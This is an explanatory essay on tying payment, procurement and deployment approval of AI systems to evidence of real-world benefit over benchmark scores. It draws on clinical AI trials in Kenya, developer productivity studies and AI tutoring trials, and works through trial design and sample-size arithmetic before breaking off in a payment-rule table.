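# Paying for and approving AI on evidence of real-world benefit

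## What it means to reward benefit rather than capability

Rewarding an AI system for real-world benefit means that its price, a supply contract, permission to operate or some other reward depends on evidence that people are better off because of it. Most of the precedents come from health care, where insurers and governments have spent decades working out whether a drug or device improves patients' lives enough to justify its cost. Their methods could in principle apply to software that reads scans or tutors children.

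In AI, buyers and investors mostly reward capability instead. A capability benchmark is a standard test that scores what an AI system can do, apart from any effect on the people who use it. A downstream benefit is an improvement that using a system causes in something people value, such as health, learning, time or money. Causation is hard to establish because a hospital can buy very accurate software in a year when its patients do better for some unrelated reason.

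### How capability earns its reward today

The launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 is a fairly typical case. Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic, is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), opened with the model's formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and its solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares its scores with rival models' on fourteen benchmarks. The same evening, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, on the site Android Authority, that it far outperformed every earlier Anthropic model.

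Leaderboards rank models by their test scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company keeps questions or answers private for 60% of the index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks the model first of 74, with 65 points against a median of 40. The nine tests measure only the model's performance, not what happens to users afterwards.

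Investors look at test scores too. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches companies for investors, gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing an earlier Claude model's 10.6-point lead on a coding test. It also estimated that businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the company's total revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares ten days after the Fable 5.2 launch.

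Money does not follow scores alone. *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* (黄, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same index in late October, yet shares in Google's parent company fell by up to about 10% after hours that day because investors disliked its spending. Customers also notice how a model performs in their own work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when the practical quality of its models slipped relative to rivals'.

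Still, nobody in this chain has to show that customers, or the people they serve, ended up better off than they would have been otherwise. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model returns, whether or not the output helps anyone. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that the proxy holds, and that decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rely on this proxy.

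### Four kinds of evidence

A knowledge test shows whether a system can answer questions. The best-known current example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many academic disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a best score of 8%. Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools. The questions have known answers, which makes marking easy and exact but also makes the exam unlike most jobs.

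**A work sample** shows whether a system can produce what a professional would produce. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, from game development to architecture, nearly all of which people had already completed. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, which is high for judgements of this sort.

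The best agent in October 2025 reached 2.5%, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The 2025 figure is therefore out of date as proof that AI cannot do paid work.

Anthropic publishes both scores for four models, and they do not move together closely.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
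| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trails Opus 5.5 by more than ten points on the exam but nearly matches it on freelance projects. Four models is a tiny sample, but it suggests that knowledge test scores only loosely predict performance even on a work sample.

**Performance in use** is how well a system works when ordinary users work with it in their own setting. For a tool that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, evidence of performance in use would show whether radiologists with the tool find more cancers, or read faster, than radiologists without it. In some trials, strong models have given weak results when real people used them.

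**Downstream benefit** is the effect on the people the AI is meant to help. With the X-ray tool, that means patients live longer or avoid needless procedures. A radiologist can find more cancers without either happening if the additional cancers were untreatable or would never have caused harm.

### Why test scores can rise while benefit stays flat

Some of the explanation is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a client has a job that a freelancer would do for H dollars. The client tries an AI agent first, pays A for the attempt and V for someone to check it, and hires the freelancer if the work fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is A + V + (1 − p)H. The client saves money only if

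A + V < p × H.

On a $200 job, an AI with a 2.5% success rate saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $5. At 41.3%, they must cost less than about $83. The higher score makes a saving far easier but does not guarantee one. If checking takes a specialist two hours at $50 an hour, the client still loses money. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the cheapest mix of human and AI work would cut the cost of the whole set of projects. Their formula uses the human price wherever the AI fails and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt and of discovering the failure. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a buyer has to pay both.

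Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need interaction with other people and projects whose results take time to judge, such as raising a website's search ranking. This was reasonable because evaluators need finished files that they can compare, but it removed much of the work whose benefit depends on what happens after delivery.

A more accurate tool may not help more patients if there is a bottleneck elsewhere in their care. In an invented example, a hospital's X-rays show 100 visible lung cancers in a year. Radiologists working alone find 80. The tool finds 90, including 12 that the radiologists miss. Because they have seen many false alarms, the radiologists dismiss half of those 12, so the hospital learns of 6 additional cancers. Its CT scanner has a long queue, and only 2 of the 6 patients get a scan soon enough to start treatment earlier. The vendor then releases a version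 that finds 95 cancers, including 16 that the radiologists miss, and they accept 8 of them. The vendor can truthfully advertise a five-point gain in accuracy, but the scanner queue is no shorter, so still only 2 patients start treatment earlier.

Competition for benchmark scores may widen the gap between those scores and what customers need. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers, customers, funders, regulators and the media all react to published benchmarks. The simulated developers learned which investments raised scores fastest, and these differed from what customers needed. Hiding the test questions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because the simulation assumed that benchmarks and needs diverge, it shows how such a gap could arise but not how large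 the real one is.

Field evidence is limited. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI. Bain's summary was that "the value didn't arrive", and 40% of the companies reported cost savings below 10%. These figures are the companies' own estimates, with no comparison group, and they predate the autumn's models. A saving of 8% is also still a benefit. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that benefit rises automatically with leaderboard scores.

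### Four terms, using the X-ray tool

Suppose the hospital caught 40% of its lung cancers at an early stage last year, bought the tool, and caught 46% this year. It also hired two radiologists in January, and would have reached 45% without the tool. The tool's true effect is therefore one percentage point, not the six the vendor claims. The 45% is the **counterfactual**, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the tool. No one can observe a counterfactual directly, so researchers estimate it, most reliably by randomly choosing which patients' X-rays go through the tool.

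The **comparator** is what the hospital compares the tool with, usually current practice. If the hospital already has two radiologists read every image, the fair comparison is with two radiologists. Comparing the tool with one tired radiologist at night will make it look better.

Early detection is a **surrogate outcome**, an early or easy measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The hospital can count early-stage cancers within months, but counting deaths from lung cancer takes years. Surrogates can mislead. If the tool finds a cancer two years sooner but the patient dies on the same day they would have without it, measured survival after diagnosis rises by two years with no benefit to the patient.

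**Preregistration** means publishing a study's question, outcomes, analysis and decision rule before the data exist. The hospital might announce that it will judge the tool on early-stage detection in patients over 50 after twelve months, and will keep it only if the rate beats the comparator by three percentage points. Without that commitment, someone could examine twenty measures and report the best one. If the tool has no effect and each measure independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

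### Three decisions that can depend on benefit

The same X-ray tool meets three gatekeepers, and each has something different to withhold.

*Payment* is the decision of whoever funds the tool's use, typically an insurer or a public health service. A payer can refuse to pay anything, or withhold part of the price until results arrive. This is the most adjustable of the three decisions because the payer can change the amount gradually and reverse the change.

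*Procurement* is how an organisation such as a hospital, school district or ministry chooses a supplier. The buyer can withhold the contract or limit its scope. A hospital, for example, can sign for two wards and hold off on the other twenty until it has evidence of benefit.

*Deployment approval* is permission to put the system into use. For medical software, a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States decides, and it can keep a product off the market or restrict who may use it. Developers of general-purpose models mostly decide for themselves, and Dave and colleagues note that frontier developers have tied their releases to internal capability thresholds. Those thresholds concern danger, so a model can pass them without any evidence that it benefits people.

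Health care has established ways to base such decisions on benefit. *Health technology assessment* (HTA) is a formal review that compares a health product's effects and costs with those of current care. Payers use it to decide whether to buy the product and at what price. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence carries out these reviews for new medicines and some devices.

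*Coverage with evidence development* (CED) means paying for a promising product on condition that researchers study the patients who receive it. A payer such as Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, later decides whether to keep paying.

An *outcome-based contract* makes part of the price depend on measured results, through either a fee the buyer withholds or a refund the seller owes. Drug companies have signed such contracts with insurers, and Medicare's ACCESS model takes a similar approach to paying for technology-supported care for chronic illness.

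### The main argument and the main doubt

The argument for rewarding benefit is that developers put effort where the reward is, so rewarding test scores leads to better test scores. If the X-ray vendor earned more only when patients did better, it would have a reason to care about false alarms, the scanner queue and whether night staff trust the tool, none of which affects its accuracy score.

The argument that the market already rewards benefit is strong where buyers can see the result, as a software team often can. Customers who get nothing from a product stop paying, and PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's existing customers spend at least 40% more each year. The argument is much weaker where buyers cannot see the result. Dave and colleagues describe AI capability as a credence good, meaning that customers cannot easily judge its quality, and the hospital's patients have even less to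 go on. Buyers do say that they want results. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision makers in which productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%) were the leading measures of AI success. But wanting results doesn't mean that buyers compare them with what would have happened without AI.

The main doubt about rewarding benefit is that evidence of it is slow and expensive to gather and hard to attribute to the tool. A few hundred X-rays with known diagnoses are enough for a rough score of an AI tool's accuracy, but showing that it saves lives can take far more patients. If 1% of patients who have a chest X-ray die of lung cancer within the study period, and the tool cuts this to 0.9%, the standard formula gives a trial size of about 148,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% error rate.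 The trial would take years, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after its previous flagship reached users. By the time the result came in, the product tested would no longer exist. Waiting also harms patients if the tool works, because those who go without it miss the benefit.

Benefits are harder to attribute to more general systems. The X-ray tool has one job, and the people it should help are easy to identify. A frontier model may write both a hospital's discharge letters and its payroll software, and no single outcome measures the benefit of both.

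## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

Nobody can test the claim that a model is good, because it doesn't specify the people, the result or the alternative. Almost any evidence can seem to support it, so a buyer who wants to pay for benefit has to replace it with a claim that could turn out to be false.

### From "the model is good" to a testable claim

Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggest asking what a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly about 65% of the time. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it reasons like a graduate scientist. The score gives even less support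 to a claim that the model benefits patients or pupils, because the test involves neither.

Medical researchers write claims of benefit in a standard form called PICO, for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. With a time limit added, a claim might read: "Among patients who visit these clinics with a new illness, fewer will have a treatment failure within 14 days if their clinician has the AI tool than if the clinician works as they do now." If the claim leaves out the population, the seller can report whichever patients did best. If it leaves out the comparator, the seller can choose a weak one. If it leaves out the time limit, the seller can always blame a disappointing result on measuring too early.

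A clinic that adopts an AI tool also pays for the training and the staff who respond to it, even if the invoice lists only the tool. The intervention should therefore be the whole arrangement, including the training and staff, as participants said at a November 2025 workshop on clinical AI held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) in the United States.

### The chain from output to outcome

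An AI tool helps someone only if the model produces an output, a user acts on it, the action changes an intermediate result, and that result changes a final outcome that people value.

| Link | Clinic assistant | Maths tutor | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Warns of a wrong prescription | Gives a useful hint | Suggests working code |
| User's action | Clinician changes the prescription | Student works through the hint | Developer checks and keeps the code |
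| Intermediate result | Fewer treatment errors | More practice questions right | More code written |
| Final outcome | Patient recovers | Student still knows the maths later | Same work done in less time |

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects and the longer-term results of using it second-order effects. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. The paper recommends starting an evaluation with a theory of change, in which evaluators and the people affected agree on the goal, the steps towards it and what would happen otherwise.

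An AI tool loses some of its benefit at each step between spotting an error and preventing a failed treatment, and these losses multiply. In a hypothetical clinic, clinicians make an important error in 30 of every 100 visits. The tool spots 20 of those errors, and the clinicians correct 10. Only one in 20 of the corrected errors would have led to a failed treatment, because most patients would have recovered anyway. The tool therefore prevents 5 failures per 1,000 visits. If a better model spots 25 of the 30 errors and clinicians still correct half of them, it prevents about 6. If the clinic instead keeps the old model and trains its clinicians to correct 15 of the 20 errors it spots, the tool prevents more failures than the better model would, 7.5 per 1,000 visits.

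Harm can travel along the same chain when a user accepts a wrong output.

### Models that do well alone and help their users little

In a trial led from Oxford, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios. Some used one of three large language models, while a control group worked without them. The revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the models performed strongly by themselves, but that the people who used them chose the right course of action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that users and models gave each other incomplete information and that users had difficulty with the models' suggestions.

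The scenarios were simulated, so the trial could not measure effects on health, and its evidence stops at the second link. It still shows that a buyer who relied on the models' own scores would have expected an improvement that did not occur.

Medical training does not remove the problem. The same summary describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians showed no statistically significant improvement in reasoning with a language model compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions. The researchers did not warn them that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false answers. Average accuracy can rise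 even when a tool introduces new errors, so a buyer should count those errors separately from the ones it prevents.

### Fewer clinical errors, no clear change in recovery

The two Kenyan studies of a tool called AI Consult trace its effects further than most studies do. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training rather than a full medical degree. AI Consult runs a language model in the background of the electronic patient record. It shows green when it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on.

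*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which had given an AI decision-support tool to a random half of the clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

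Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size.

A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

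After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw figures, perhaps because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not establish that patients recovered more often with the tool.

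The intermediate results improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. A buyer would therefore have owed the full price under a contract that paid for better decisions, but nothing under one that paid for recovery.

Two things may explain why the trial did not show a clear benefit. The first is that clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice, even though experts rated 918 of 1,000 red-alert outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of those 1,000 cases and partly in 573. The second is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for improvement. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for software that only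 gives advice. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit remains possible.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Software seems an easier case, because the buyer can see the work and time is valuable in itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability.

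The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The choice of outcome mattered a great deal. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time. A manager who counted lines or asked the staff would have reported a large gain. Becker and colleagues avoided both mistakes by defining each task before randomly assigning it, then measuring how long it took.

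Those results describe the AI coding tools of early 2025 and are now out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

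Delay makes it harder for a buyer to compare an AI tool fairly with "no AI". Once people depend on the tool, those who will agree to go without it are an unusual group, which biases the result. The best time to run the comparison is before everyone has the tool.

### AI tutors and the hours that students spend with them

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini model for half of their maths lessons over eight weeks, in sessions that teachers planned and led. An outside organisation wrote and marked the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval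 is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, which leaves out about a fifth of those enrolled.

The effect in Tennessee was much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. Pupils in daily remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy's online lessons with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils instead of giving them the answer. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. According to the abstract, this is similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI.

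In a third trial, run in the same Tennessee county, the benefit depended on how the AI was built into the exercises. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomised more than 6,000 pupils who used NUMI, a maths practice program, to work with or without AI and with or without a rule that they master exercises before moving on. In tests a week later, the best evidence of lasting gains was among pupils who had both the AI and the mastery rule, but those gains were statistically borderline and concentrated on material the pupils had practised.

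These trials differ in country, product and design, so their results can't be used to rank the tutors, but they suggest that much depends on the second link. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classrooms spent at least 12 hours with the tutor. In the Khanmigo trial, pupils rarely used the tutor, and Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use it well but "most students don't use it that way." LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two half-hour sessions.

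Supervised practice can increase both how much pupils use educational software and how much they learn. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied Khan Academy in India, where extra support included protected practice time and supervision in class. Weekly use rose from 7.2 minutes to 47.4, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. A school that buys the licences without scheduling supervised practice is not buying the programme the study tested.

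### Compare with the care or teaching people actually get

The comparator should be actual current practice. PHTI's participants argued this strongly for health care, where only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. If the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is an unskilled therapist or no care, a trial against an excellent therapist compares the chatbot with an option that most patients don't have.

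Comparing a tool only with neglect sets a low bar, because the tool can do better and still be a poor way to spend the money. Evaluations should add a second comparator wherever the buyer could afford a proven alternative. Before Penda used language models, it built simple reminders into its patient record. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic with neither system should want to know how AI Consult compares with the reminders as well as with nothing.

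The comparator should also isolate what the buyer is paying for. A school with no maths software can compare Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with ordinary remedial lessons. A school that already has Khan Academy and is deciding whether to add Khanmigo needs to compare the software with and without it. In the Khanmigo trial, the first comparison shows a small gain, and the second might show none.

Current practice varies from place to place and changes over time. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that Penda's regular audits and feedback left less for AI Consult to improve, and that weaker clinics might gain more. Where staff already use an AI model every day, current practice includes that model, so a fair test compares a new product with the old one.

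### Which harms and which groups to measure

A claim of benefit needs a list of possible harms, and the chain helps identify them. The output can be dangerous. Experts in Agweyu and colleagues' study rated 42 of the 1,000 red-alert outputs somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The user can come to rely on bad advice or lose skill. The tool can also take time from other people. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, which could mean a longer queue in a busy clinic. In the second study, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not be permanent.

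Rare harms need a different approach, because a trial large enough to measure an average benefit will usually be too small to rule them out. In the second Penda study, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not show that the two arms were equally safe. PHTI's participants favoured safety floors, such as a threshold for adverse events, that become stricter if harm increases. A buyer can set such a floor in advance and not let a good average result offset a breach.

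An average effect also doesn't show who benefits. In Sierra Leone, each standard deviation of starting skill raised the effect of the tutor by 0.195. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. A ministry that bought the tutor to help struggling pupils catch up would have widened the gap. The buyer should therefore name the groups it cares about before the study and keep the list short, because testing many groups produces false positives, just as testing many outcomes does.

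The result should cover everyone who was offered the tool, whether or not they used it. Sellers have a reason to prefer the figure for active users. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, "anchors" on the effect of 0.14 standard deviations that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of active participation. That figure is legitimate and useful to a school that can guarantee participation, but a district that pays for every pupil gets the average effect across all pupils offered the tool, which is 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations.

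### When an early measure can stand in for the final one

A surrogate outcome is acceptable when there is good evidence that changing it changes the outcome that matters, not just that the two are correlated. For example, pupils who can answer three maths questions in a row correctly probably know more maths than those who can't. In the NUMI trial, more pupils reached three in a row when Oreopoulos and colleagues made them master a skill before moving on, but this mastery practice did not by itself improve their scores on a test a week later. A contract that paid for runs of three would have rewarded the practice anyway.

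A buyer can ask three questions about a proposed surrogate. Is there a plausible mechanism that connects it to the final outcome? Have earlier randomised trials measured both, and did products with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome? Could this product change the surrogate through some other mechanism?

The third question is the hardest for AI. Korom and colleagues estimated a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians graded the clinical records, but 22% and 19% when two OpenAI models graded them. AI Consult also uses an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model would grade favorably. Physicians' grades are imperfect too, since pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, but the tool was not teaching clinicians to write notes that suited physician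 graders.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of benefit. In the same study, 7.9% of patients whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The first group may have been content because they got the pills they wanted. A vendor with a target for keeping patients from seeking care elsewhere could meet it by encouraging needless antibiotics.

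In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

Final outcomes are easier to prefer in principle than in practice. PHTI's participants wanted measures of clinical outcome instead of proxies, yet the institute's list of possible outcome measures includes medication adherence and patient engagement, which can both rise while patients stay ill. Blood pressure control, also on the list, is a much better proxy, because many randomised trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes.

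### How long to wait

The final outcome should determine the time horizon. Fourteen days of follow-up suits clinics where 60% of patients have a fever or infection, but it is too short for the high blood pressure and diabetes that the same clinics treat. Google tested pupils at the end of an eight-week programme, so the results don't show whether they kept what they had learned.

Measuring too early can also make a tool look worse than it is. In AI Consult's first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The 13% reduction came later, after Penda had made the software faster and coached clinicians to act on the alerts. A buyer should allow a settling-in period and fix its length in advance, so that the seller can't extend it until the results improve.

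Final outcomes will take too long to measure for many buyers. The trial of lung cancer deaths in the previous section would need nearly 300,000 patients and several years. A validated surrogate can make the wait much shorter. Suppose an AI tool helps patients adjust their blood pressure medicine, and earlier drug trials show that each 10-point fall in blood pressure prevents a quarter of strokes. If the tool lowers average pressure by 4 points, the expected reduction in strokes is 1 − 0.75^0.4, or about 11%. If 2% of patients would otherwise have a stroke within five years, that is roughly 2 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients over that period.

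A trial would need more than 60,000 patients in each group for five years to detect the fall in strokes directly. It would need about 220 in each group for perhaps six months to detect the 4-point fall in blood pressure, assuming a typical spread of 15 points between patients. The buyer can then calculate the strokes avoided and base the price on that. This shortcut is sound if the tool works by getting patients onto the same kinds of drugs as in the earlier trials, but not if it only teaches them to take readings when they are relaxed.

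Changes of model version are a manageable problem if the buyer evaluates the service rather than one version of the model. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial and let classrooms use whichever was current. The result therefore applies to teacher-led lessons with an up-to-date Gemini. A later version may not do as well, but a validated surrogate outcome gives the buyer a quick way to check.

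Most uses of AI do not yet have a validated surrogate, so somebody has to do one long study before others can rely on a short one. Clinical errors are an obvious candidate for a surrogate. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial that far. Penda receives about 400,000 visits a year, and slightly under half met the eligibility and consent rules of the first study. At that rate the clinics would see enough eligible patients in a little over half a year, although following them all up would be expensive. If such a trial showed how many admissions each avoided error prevents, a clinic could use the error rate to judge the next version of AI Consult within weeks.

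## Writing the evidence plan before the trial

After choosing an outcome and a comparator, the buyer publicly preregisters them, along with the analysis and the payment rule, before the first person joins the study. Medical researchers call the full plan a protocol.

### What the buyer fixes in advance

Suppose a health insurer is considering an AI tool that helps clinicians treat chest infections, and 20% of these patients come back unwell within 14 days. The insurer's plan starts with the population (adults with a new chest infection at the insurer's clinics) and the comparator (the care those clinics give now, with whatever software they already use). It then needs one primary outcome, the only result that can trigger payment, and can list other outcomes as secondary.

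The definition of the outcome has to be exact. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial's data under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. For the chest infection tool, the definition of "comes back unwell" would have to specify which clinics and diagnoses count, and whether a phone call does.

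The insurer also needs to decide the smallest effect worth paying for. If the tool costs $6 per patient and the insurer values each avoided return at $200, the tool has to prevent 3 returns per 100 patients to break even, which means reducing the return rate from 20% to 17%. A smaller reduction might be real but still not justify the price.

Analysts count patients in the group that the researchers assigned them to. The insurer must also decide in advance which adjustments to make, because adjustments can reverse the result, as they did in the second Penda trial. If the analysts in that trial had been free to choose afterwards, they could have picked either result.

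The evidence plan also needs a rule for missing data. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI science tutor, on pupils in English secondary schools. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group lost 27.7%, so the remaining pupils in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. An insurer could decide before a trial that it will treat the result as inconclusive if more than, say, 15% of patients drop out.

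Finally, the plan needs a stopping rule. If the tool has no effect and the insurer tests the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 14%. The insurer can avoid this by looking only once, at the end, or by demanding much stronger evidence at each early look. The plan can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm.

### How many patients the trial needs

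For two equal groups, the standard formula for the number of people in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% error rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 17%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3011 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,620 patients per group. The size of the effect matters most, because the formula squares it. To detect a fall of only 1.5 points, the insurer would need about 10,800 per group.

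That calculation assumes that patients' outcomes are independent of each other. If the insurer randomises clinicians rather than patients, and each clinician has 50 patients, outcomes within a clinician's group will be somewhat alike. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity, and a value of 0.02 means that about 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians rather than between patients of the same clinician. Even a correlation this small multiplies the required number by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98, to about 5,190 patients, or 104 clinicians, per group.

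Adding more patients per clinician doesn't help much. With 200 patients per clinician, the trial would still need about 65 clinicians and 13,000 patients in each group. Recruiting more clinicians is usually a better use of money.

### What the payer does at each result

A statistically significant result does not show that the tool is worth its price. With 2,620 individually randomised patients per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the measured fall. A measured fall of 2.2 points would therefore be significant but well short of the 3 points the insurer needs. The insurer can set a rule for such results before the trial, such as the following.

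| Measured fall in returns | What the data support | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | A benefit, probably large enough | Pays the full $6 |
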